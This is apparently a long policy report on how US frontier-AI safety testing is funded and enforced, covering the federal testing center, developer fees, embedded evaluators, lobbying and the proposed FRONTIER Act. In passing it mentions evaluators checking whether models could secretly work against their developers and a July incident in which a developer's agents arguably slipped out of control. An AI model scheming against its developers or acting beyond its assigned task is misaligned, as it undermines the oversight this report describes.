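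The center was never very independent. The commerce secretary is a political appointee whom the president can fire, and no statute protects the center's staff or findings. Moving three officials would shorten a chain of command that already ended with the president, leaving fewer people between a tester and an official with a political interest in the result. That would make findings easier to change. Regular publication would be the best protection, because outsiders could compare the center's reports with those of the British institute. The halt in publication removes that protection just as the center's officials move closer to the president's staff.

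Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to the Energy, State or Defense Department, partly because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety testing. The Energy Department also has supercomputers and national security expertise. A move there might reduce the conflict and give the testers better equipment, but the president would still appoint the department's head.

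### Does a legal duty depend on the center's budget?

Suppose Congress passed a law that required developers to submit models for testing before release. Some people who want a larger budget for the center would argue that the law could fail without one. Their argument has three premises:

1. A developer may release its model if the government misses the deadline for testing it.
2. At busy times, the center will have more models than it can test before their deadlines.
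3. With more money, the center could test more of them in time.

The center's budget therefore partly determines how often the law holds a model back until someone has tested it. An administration or a Congress that disliked the law could keep the center small and so weaken the law without repealing any of it.

Whether a missed deadline frees the developer depends on how Congress writes the law. It would under OpenAI's blueprint and under the bill by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler. Their bill would give the government 30 days to review a model, with the option of 30 more, MeriTalk reports. If the review finished in time, the developer would generally have to follow the reviewers' recommendations before releasing the model. Congress could instead extend the deadline when the center is overloaded, but then the government's lack of staff would delay developers.

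Under the Gottheimer and Lawler bill, the NSA's budget would matter more than the center's because the NSA would do the reviews. A finished review can hold up a release, so a model that reviewers would have stopped could be released if they did not finish. OpenAI's blueprint relies on the center, which could not block a release. A larger budget would only let the center give the developer and the public more findings before release.

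It is harder to show that the center would be overloaded. If five developers each submitted four models a year and each test took 30 days, the center would test 20 models a year, or fewer than two at a time on average. A small office might manage that. But developers do not space their releases evenly, and Anthropic and OpenAI both had major new models in June 2026. If several models arrived in the same week, the center could miss deadlines even if its staff had had little to do the month before.

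No public record shows how often the center runs out of time, and this can't be inferred from the number of evaluations it has completed. Congress could ask the center how many tests it had to shorten or turn down for lack of staff. The answer would be better evidence for setting the center's budget than comparisons with Britain or with Anthropic's revenue.

More money would probably speed up some tests more than others. NIST (2026) lists automated tests of general skills such as mathematics and software engineering among the center's work. With more computing power, the center could run many of these at once. Tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks also involve other agencies, and probably need specialists whom the center would struggle to hire quickly. NIST doesn't expect to fill new posts immediately, so Congress would have to raise the budget well before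 a testing law took effect.

Even if reviewers missed their deadline, the Gottheimer and Lawler bill would still require the developer to give the government access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and release plans. Reviewers could run the most important tests first and warn other officials if they found something alarming. The government would know more about the model than it does about one whose developer never joins the voluntary scheme. But if a danger appeared only in tests the reviewers had not reached, the public would already be using the model when someone found it.

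Developers have no legal duty to submit their models to the center, and a larger budget would not create one. Transformer says that under the current arrangement, the center might lack the authority to do its job even with as much money as the British institute. With $100 million a year, the center could test every model it received, but a developer could still decline to submit its next one.

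## Company money: what developers have paid for, and how they could pay for federal oversight

Developers could share the cost of the federal testing center with taxpayers. Drug makers and nuclear operators already cover much of the cost of the agencies that regulate them. But a federal agency usually needs permission from Congress before it can spend a company's money. Developers have so far paid for outside evaluators, research funds and lobbying. They have given the center access to their models, but no cash payment to it is publicly known.

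### Why the center can't simply accept a check

Suppose the fictional Tern Labs gives the center $5 million. Under the Miscellaneous Receipts Act, an official who receives money for the government must deposit it in the Treasury unless another law allows an exception. The center could not spend any of Tern's money, on testing or anything else, until Congress appropriated it.

The rule protects Congress's control over spending. Without it, an agency that Congress had deliberately kept small could grow by asking companies for money, including the companies it examines. A separate law generally bars agencies from accepting free labor, so Tern could not lend the center three engineers instead unless another law allowed it.

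Congress has made several exceptions, and the best known is the user fee. Drug makers have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products since 1992, and in fiscal 2026 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. These fees cover roughly two-thirds of what the FDA spends on reviewing human drugs. Congress renews the program every five years, and the FDA can collect the fees only if Congress keeps up its own funding for the reviews. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses. It bills them by the hour for reviewing applications and charges an annual fee for each operating reactor.

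Under a levy, a company pays because it belongs to a regulated group, whether or not it asks for a review that year. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation that Congress created in 2002, inspects the firms that audit publicly traded companies. Those companies must pay most of the board's costs, and larger ones pay more. The board does not need an annual appropriation.

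Companies can also contribute voluntarily. Under a cooperative research and development agreement, a company and a federal laboratory work together on a specified project. The company can contribute money, staff or equipment, and the laboratory can contribute anything except money. Congress has separately allowed the commerce secretary to accept gifts that support the department's work.

Some agencies have a nonprofit foundation that raises private money for their projects. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) canceled a $100 million trial on the health effects of moderate drinking. Alcohol companies had agreed to pay for most of the trial through the NIH's foundation. A review found that NIH staff had courted the companies and framed the study in a way that favored finding a benefit.

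NIST, the agency that houses the center, can already use gifts and cooperative research agreements. It used such agreements to enroll members in the AI consortium that all sixteen White House signatories joined. It also charges for calibrating instruments and sells reference materials, such as peanut butter that food laboratories use to check their equipment. NIST might be able to charge for AI tests similarly, but nobody would have to buy one. A compulsory fee or levy would need a new law, and so would a foundation for NIST. Members of Congress proposed a foundation in 2024, but NIST doesn't appear to have one yet.

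### What a $100 million fee would cost

Representative Jay Obernolte has said the center needs closer to $100 million a year. If five developers split that equally, each would pay $20 million a year. That is 0.4 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion a year, and about 0.04 percent for Anthropic at the revenue rate it reported in May.

Equal shares would be hardest on the smallest company. Suppose the five developers together earn $100 billion, of which the largest earns $50 billion and Tern earns $1 billion. A $20 million fee would be 2 percent of Tern's revenue but 0.04 percent of the largest company's. If Congress instead charged every developer 0.1 percent of revenue, Tern would pay $1 million and the largest company $50 million. This seems fairer, but the center would get half its money from one developer.

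The center could also charge for each test. At 20 models a year, it would need $5 million per model, close to what the FDA charges for a new drug application. Its income would rise and fall with the number of tests, but it would still have salaries to pay in a quiet year. As long as testing is voluntary, a developer could also avoid the fee by not submitting its model. The FDA doesn't have this problem, because a company cannot legally sell a new drug without the agency's approval.

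### The risk of depending on the companies

Suppose Tern gives the center $10 million a year, which doubles its budget. The center then finds that Tern's new model can help a novice break into a power company's network. Tern could stop giving, and the center would then have to lay off half its staff. Tern's executives would not need to threaten anyone, because the testers would know this before they wrote their report.

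A compulsory fee reduces the problem, because Tern would owe the same amount regardless of the report's findings. But developers as a group could still ask Congress to lower the fee or let it expire. FDA officials negotiate goals for review speed with the drug industry before each five-year renewal of the industry's fees. Critics say this encourages the agency to treat drug makers as clients. Defenders reply that patients benefit from quick decisions and that the goals do not oblige the FDA to approve a drug.

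Congress could reduce the danger further by paying part of the budget itself and giving companies no say in how the center runs its tests. Public money also carries a risk, because an administration that disliked the center's findings could ask Congress to cut the center's budget. That is one argument for having more than one source of funding.

### What developers have given government testers

Developers have contributed to the federal center in kind, by supplying models and some of their engineers' time. The 2024 agreements also provided for joint work on evaluating models and reducing their risks, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Nobody has published an estimate of what this help is worth. A developer that shares more models without contributing money also adds to the center's workload.

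Developers have also offered the government products at low prices. Anthropic offered two versions of its Claude model to all three branches of government for $1 in August 2025, a month after the Pentagon gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Officials who use Claude for tasks such as summarizing documents are customers, and the discount does not help anyone examine Anthropic.

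### Research funds in America and Britain

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, announced an AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The fund makes grants to outside researchers who study how to test frontier models. Their work could help government testers, but none of the money goes into the center's budget.

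Competing companies have to be careful about managing such a fund together because of competition law. A plan in Tech Policy Press would put an independent nonprofit in charge of a larger fund to pay for independent assessments of AI. The AI Safety Fund started this way, under the Meridian Institute. The plan would also require assessors to have a record of finding faults in AI systems and good security of their own.

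In February 2026 OpenAI pledged $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that the British government's AI Security Institute set up in 2025. Amazon's cloud business has supplied the project with computing credits. The grants pay outside researchers who work on keeping AI systems under control. They do not pay for the institute's own tests of OpenAI's models, which makes a conflict of interest less likely, although the institute may still value a donor's goodwill.

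### OpenAI's $5 million program

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI offered $5 million to what it called "democratic government oversight bodies" in its announcement, *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026). The program is for institutions that oversee how governments use AI for national security, not for oversight of AI developers.

Suppose an intelligence agency uses an AI model to decide which intercepted messages its analysts should read first. An inspector general wants to know whether the model caused the agency to break surveillance rules. Under the program, OpenAI could train the inspector's staff and give them tools to examine the model's inputs and outputs. The inquiry would cover the agency but not OpenAI's own safety practices, such as how it contains its agents during training.

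The $5 million consists of training, technical support and OpenAI credits. The announcement doesn't give the amount for each or name any recipients. If OpenAI sells its service at a profit, the credits cost it less than their face value, so the program may cost the company well under $5 million.

The program could still do some good. OpenAI is probably right that small teams with paper-era methods cannot review systems that work at machine speed. It also says that the institutions would keep control of their evidence and findings, and that the tools would work with other companies' models where feasible. But an inspector might sometimes use OpenAI's software to review a decision that an agency made with an OpenAI model. If the two systems shared a weakness, the inspector could miss it.

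### Paying outside evaluators

In 2024, Anthropic offered to fund outside organizations that build tests for AI models. The Stack reported that it was not immediately clear how Anthropic would share the results with the rest of the industry. Evaluators have since become much more important to the industry, but they still lack a settled source of income. "The problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a story carried by Formosa Deportiva.

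Some evaluators refuse developers' money. The nonprofit METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it model access and tokens, the units used to measure model usage (METR's *Featured Research*). METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. But the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits, has accepted money from people who work at AI companies. The Decoder reports that the institute raised $7.5 million, including contributions from these employees, which their employers cannot withdraw because the money is the employees' own.

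An evaluator that refuses a developer's payment still depends on the developer for access, so it isn't fully independent. METR (2026) disclosed in June that it had tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. OpenAI could therefore have blocked publication without having paid METR.

METR's other work that spring gives some reassurance. Anthropic had published a report on the risks of using its models to automate research, and METR (2026) judged in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticized Anthropic's survey of how staff used the models, partly for its sample size and how it framed the questions. It published this criticism even though it needed Anthropic's cooperation for future work.

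### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host in September 2026 can watch a model during training and talk to the people building it, while ordinary testers usually see a nearly finished product.

On September 18, six days after Dario Amodei made the pledge, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company "expects to invest at least $1 billion" in this area over five years. That is expected spending on building capacity in general, not Accenture's fee. Spread evenly, Anthropic's $1 billion would be $200 million a year, 20 times the federal center's appropriation.

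Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. It says that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources", The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that, to be independent, an evaluator should not be owned or governed by a frontier company, should not do other significant business with such companies, and should not be paid according to what it finds.

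Accenture seems to fail the second of those conditions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, under a partnership from December 2025. A harsh report could put that business at risk as well as the evaluation contract. The evaluation arrangement is not exclusive, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators who might notice what Accenture missed.

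METR joined in October on better terms. Six of its employees received Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, but they couldn't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can object to redactions publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, reports these terms and adds that the company had become more open during the negotiations.

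Anthropic plans three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest level, they study a narrow subject and need approval to publish. At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. At the highest level, they also get access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started at the lowest level, with one chapter of a risk report. In October, only METR was at the highest level. Anthropic paid Faculty but gave it less access than METR, which worked at its own expense.

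METR was to use its own funds at Anthropic, but some people doubt that this makes it independent. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, points to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties could make an evaluator too friendly to a developer even if the developer doesn't pay it. METR's critical review in May is some evidence that it isn't too friendly, but one report isn't enough to be sure. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed embedded evaluators but warned more broadly against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

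### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16, two months after Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. OpenAI gives each a different task and different access.

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Reported terms |
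|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest training run of one type | METR sets priorities within the agreed scope |
| Transluce | Examine OpenAI's own tests of model behavior | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
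| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's researchers; some findings published |

The work is useful, but assessors have much less access than an employee does. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

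The limits on talking to staff also bar Apollo from reporting what an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that their team switched off a monitor for a weekend to finish a training run. If the logs don't show this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable.

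Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what its assessors examine. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements include several of the terms the article objects to. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can ask to speak with employees who are not on the approved list.

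Employees may hesitate to speak even when the rules allow it. In October, OpenAI fired three staff members, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, a colleague who heard about the case might say less to Apollo.

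Short visits also limit what assessors can find. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and another nonprofit spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material to review that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, and one of the researchers said the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong. Apollo's four months should allow more careful work.

METR doesn't take payment, but it is less clear whether or how much OpenAI pays the other three assessors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that might sell itself to the company it examines has a reason to stay on good terms with it, although refusing that much money suggests that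 Goodfire values its independence.

thezvi welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to set it up. But he notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an evaluator's main job. OpenAI says the program also supports its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord asks for outside review of a company's controls, so the pilot could satisfy part of it while falling short of Altman's pledge.

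Public accounts of these arrangements don't say who can end them early. Apollo's and Transluce's first assessments at OpenAI will expire, though OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a second, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. No federal law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to renew an agreement. An evaluator can also leave, and METR could do so without losing any fees. Its departure would warn the public that something was wrong, but METR would then have nobody inside the company to watch what happened next.

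### A clearinghouse between developers and evaluators

An auditor hired by an AI developer knows that the developer can hire a different one next year. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect a fee from developers that chose to join, and decide which auditor examined which developer.

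Under this plan, Tern would pay the clearinghouse, which would assign one of, say, ten accredited auditors. The auditor could criticize Tern without risking its next job, because Tern would not choose who gets the work. This goes further than the rules for financial audits. Publicly traded companies must use auditing firms registered with a federal oversight board, but they still choose and pay those firms.

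The fee is opt-in, so a developer that feared a bad result could stay out. Congress could remove that choice by making the fee compulsory, or federal agencies could buy models only from members. The clearinghouse would also need protection from political pressure, since officials who controlled the assignments could send the toughest auditor to a company they disliked. The proposal relies on private auditors partly on the expectation that recent Supreme Court decisions will weaken the independence of federal agencies. For the same reason, Congress would have to design the clearinghouse carefully.

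The federal testing center could use a similar system without a clearinghouse. Developers would pay a compulsory fee to the center, which would hire outside specialists when it lacked staff. Anyone testing Tern's model for the center would not have to negotiate access or payment with Tern.

### What developers spend on lobbying

Developers have rapidly increased their lobbying spending. Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). By mid-2026 it had spent more than in all of 2025 (Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026)).

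In the third quarter, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. These figures come from federal filings and add up to $5.79 million. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at about $7.5 million, which is harder to check. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to accounting, because Nvidia used a definition of lobbying from tax law while the other two used the one in the lobbying law. The different definitions mean the companies' figures are not strictly comparable, but they don't make clear why the watchdog's total is higher.

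Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of the year and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), citing the Financial Times. Over the first nine months, the two companies together spent about $9.4 million, almost as much as Congress gives the center for a year. Older technology companies spend far more. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, but that covers every issue it lobbies on.

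Lobbying filings name the subjects that a company raised but usually don't give its position, so they rarely show whether it opposed oversight. In the third quarter, OpenAI's subjects included cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and systems of safety oversight, while Anthropic's included export controls and children's online safety, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. OpenAI's lobbyists could have been asking for a bigger testing center or a weaker one. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks the companies want to deter regulation and to win government support for their industry.

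Anthropic expects to invest $200 million a year in evaluation, far more than its lobbying budget, so it would also be wrong to say that developers spend more on lobbying than on safety checks. But the money will benefit evaluators whom Anthropic selects, while the government's own testers are still waiting for a funding increase.

### Campaign money on both sides

Political spending is much larger than spending on lobbying. By April 2026, major AI players had put almost $200 million into super PACs for the midterm elections, according to Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that studies money in politics (quoted in Fortune, 2026). A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. The total seems to combine money from companies and wealthy individuals, who may not want the same things.

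The best-known of these groups, Leading the Future, opposes many state AI laws. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* reports. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's frontier safety law and was running for Congress. An affiliated group spent $118,350 on one early round of ads against him. Brockman's support is personal and should not be counted as OpenAI's. Meta has put company money into its own super PACs.

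In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million of company money to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. That is twice the center's annual appropriation. The industry's opponents of regulation still appear to have more money. But Anthropic's gift shows that Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, was exaggerating when he complained that all the money is on the side of no regulation.

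Several people connected to AI companies have also given to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports President Trump. The New Republic's *Trump Quietly Killed AI Safeguard After Accepting Millions* lists $25 million from Brockman and his wife and $5 million from Elon Musk, both in 2025. Tools for Humanity, a company separate from OpenAI that Altman also co-founded, gave $5 million of its own money shortly before Trump's inauguration.

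The New Republic connects these gifts to the end of a proposed Biden-era rule that would have required developers to report to the government on their work with powerful models. Trump rescinded Biden's AI order nine days after the gift from Tools for Humanity, and the administration withdrew the proposed rule that December. But in July 2024, months before any of these donations, the Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, so Trump might well have done the same without the gifts. The timing can't show what the donors hoped to get or whether they got it.

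## Binding obligations: which duties developers can be made to meet

The effect of a binding obligation depends on who can enforce it, against whom, and with what penalty. Suppose Tern Labs, a fictional company with $1 billion in annual revenue, releases a frontier model without publishing the safety report that California requires. The state's attorney general can sue Tern for up to $1 million. Neither Tern's customers nor its competitors can sue under that law. Smaller developers also have to publish a report, but the fine applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so their duty is much closer to a voluntary pledge.

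Congress has not passed any such duty for frontier developers. Three states and the European Union have.

### The laws in force or with a date

| Law | Developers covered | What they owe | Maximum penalty | What developers said before it passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports, whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI asked for other commitments to count as compliance |
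| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety disclosures and incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape it |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Similar safeguards, plus a yearly independent audit | – | Anthropic and OpenAI took part in negotiations |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models, since August 2025 | Anyone offering such models in the EU; extra duties above 10^25 operations | Documentation and copyright policy; for the largest models, risk assessment, incident reports and security | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | OpenAI lobbied for lighter rules |

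The dash marks a figure missing from the accounts cited here. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes the two companies' role in the New York and Illinois laws. It also quotes a reporter's view that a federal bill modeled on those laws would face less resistance because the companies had already influenced the requirements.

New York's legislature first passed a bill that barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. After the industry lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, she negotiated changes, and the final law dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

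In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI never asked California to drop SB 53 by name, but under its proposal it could have used its 2024 access agreement, which carries no known penalty, to satisfy a state duty that does carry one. Eleven months later, OpenAI's Chris Lehane praised California for having "established the core disclosure framework".

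The American fines are small for companies of this size. The EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of a year's revenue, which would be about $1.4 billion at the rate Anthropic reported in May, more than a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that California's law does not include. In 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then took the remark back within days.

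The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has the same duties under the act, but it gave up a convenient way to show that it meets them.

### Making a company follow its own framework

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The company still writes its own rules, as it did under the Seoul commitments, but California can now fine it for breaking them.

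In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model combined high cyber ability with the capacity to act alone for long periods. A court might accept that reading, so a company can benefit from ambiguous wording in its own framework unless someone else sets minimum requirements.

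A developer can also rewrite its framework. California requires it to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but doesn't require the new version to be as strict as the old one. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026 and explained why, which would probably comply with this law.

### The federal reporting rule that never took effect

For about a year, the federal government required some AI developers to submit reports. President Biden's October 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies training the most powerful models, and the White House said in January 2024 that it was compelling those companies to report their safety test results.

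In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a rule to make this permanent. Companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, planned to do so within six months, or owned a computing cluster above a certain size. The bureau would then have sent them questions about the training, the protection of model weights and the results of red-teaming, and they would have had 30 days to answer.

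Under the rule, officials would have learned which companies were training large models before those models were finished. Without it, they learn this only if the companies choose to tell them. The rule did not require any particular test or give the bureau power to stop a release.

Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president gather information from industry for national defense. Anyone who willfully refused to answer risked a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Republicans and conservative groups objected that Congress had written the act for military supply and emergencies, and that Biden was using it to regulate a commercial technology. They had a point about the act's history, although presidents of both parties have used it for many purposes besides weapons. The New Republic, citing a report by The Lever, says that AI investors and companies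 such as OpenAI also objected to the requirement.

A federal duty that rests on an executive order lasts only as long as a president wants it to. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the proposed rule. The proposal stayed on the government's regulatory agenda until the administration formally withdrew it in December 2025. By then California had passed its own reporting law.

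### H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal bill is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page bipartisan draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. As Saxena explains, a single bill of that breadth might have gone to eight committees, so they split it into eleven bills for the Science Committee and the FRONTIER Act, which covers frontier safety. The act sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below.

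| Tier | Threshold | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Public report on each new model; report of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published framework, yearly audit, registration, regular summaries of risks from internal use |
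| Very large | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

If Tern has earned $3 billion in three years and spent $4 billion on AI, it belongs to the middle tier. Its auditor checks whether Tern follows its own framework. A very large developer also needs an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework is good enough. This second check would address the main weakness of OpenAI's blueprint, under which a company with a weak framework could pass its audit.

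The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. If a verifier thinks a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the expected loss is $100 million, so a model expected to bring $5 billion in benefits would pass easily. But the benefits would go mostly to the developer and its customers, while the people harmed in a disaster might never have used the model. The verifier would also have to estimate a probability that nobody yet knows how to measure well.

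H.R. 9925's reporting duties would be broader than those in California's SB 53. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, whereas H.R. 9925 counts any loss of control. The July attack on Hugging Face would arguably qualify, but the bill does not define "loss of control", and a company could say that its agents had been pursuing the task it gave them. The 72-hour reporting period would begin only once the developer has good reason to believe that an incident occurred.

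A developer that broke the transparency or reporting rules could owe up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continued, or up to $30 million after 30 days. The U.S. attorney general could sue, and so could state attorneys general who joined the scheme.

Large developers would also pay a user fee, the first in any of the main federal proposals on frontier safety. The bill limits the fee to the cost of administering the register of developers, so it would not fund model testing. Developers would pay their auditors directly, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the payment could not depend on the audit's result.

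The bill would give most of its new powers, including the power to license verifiers, to an under secretary of commerce for AI security rather than to the federal testing center. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary.

### Who would do the verifying

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the bill, argues that licensed private verifiers could attract former engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and experts from government institutes. It adds that the verifiers could change their methods as models change, without waiting for Congress.

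Amuse, a commentator on X, worries that too few organizations would qualify as verifiers. If three firms could do the work and each had a nine-month queue, the shortage would restrict developers almost as much as a ban. The worry is reasonable, but for the first few years the bill errs toward leniency. The duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the department licenses one with room for a client. If it never licensed one, the duty would never begin. An administration that disliked the law could therefore keep its strictest requirement from taking effect by processing applications slowly.

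The under secretary could also raise, but not lower, the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2029 were as dangerous as one trained with 10^26 is today, its developer would not be covered until Congress changed the law.

### An emergency brake with rules

H.R. 9925 would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would have to state the conditions for lifting it. It would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made new findings. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who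 did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Anthropic had none of these protections when the government used export controls against its models in June. Under the bill, any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's own procedure. But officials could presumably still act on other grounds. A narrow jailbreak that exposes minor software flaws might not amount to a catastrophic risk, so the June episode could happen again under the same export laws. Developers also could not challenge most provisional orders in court until a final order followed, and the bill requires the government to publish only the final orders.

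### Trahan's revision and Gottheimer's alternative

On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a stricter version. It would expand independent verification, create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Lau and colleagues add that it would require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

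Representative Josh Gottheimer and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the June draft, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment", Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports. His own bill with Representative Mike Lawler would have the National Security Agency itself review models, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation*. The bill is narrower than H.R. 9925 but would give the government a larger role in a model's release. It covers help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and MeriTalk notes that it would also require a new review after a substantial modification.

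NSA staff have security clearances and no client to please, but they work in secret and report to the president. A licensed verifier can speak more freely but depends on the developer for income. The two bills mostly cover different questions, so Congress could have the NSA test models for weapons-related capabilities and verifiers check how companies are run.

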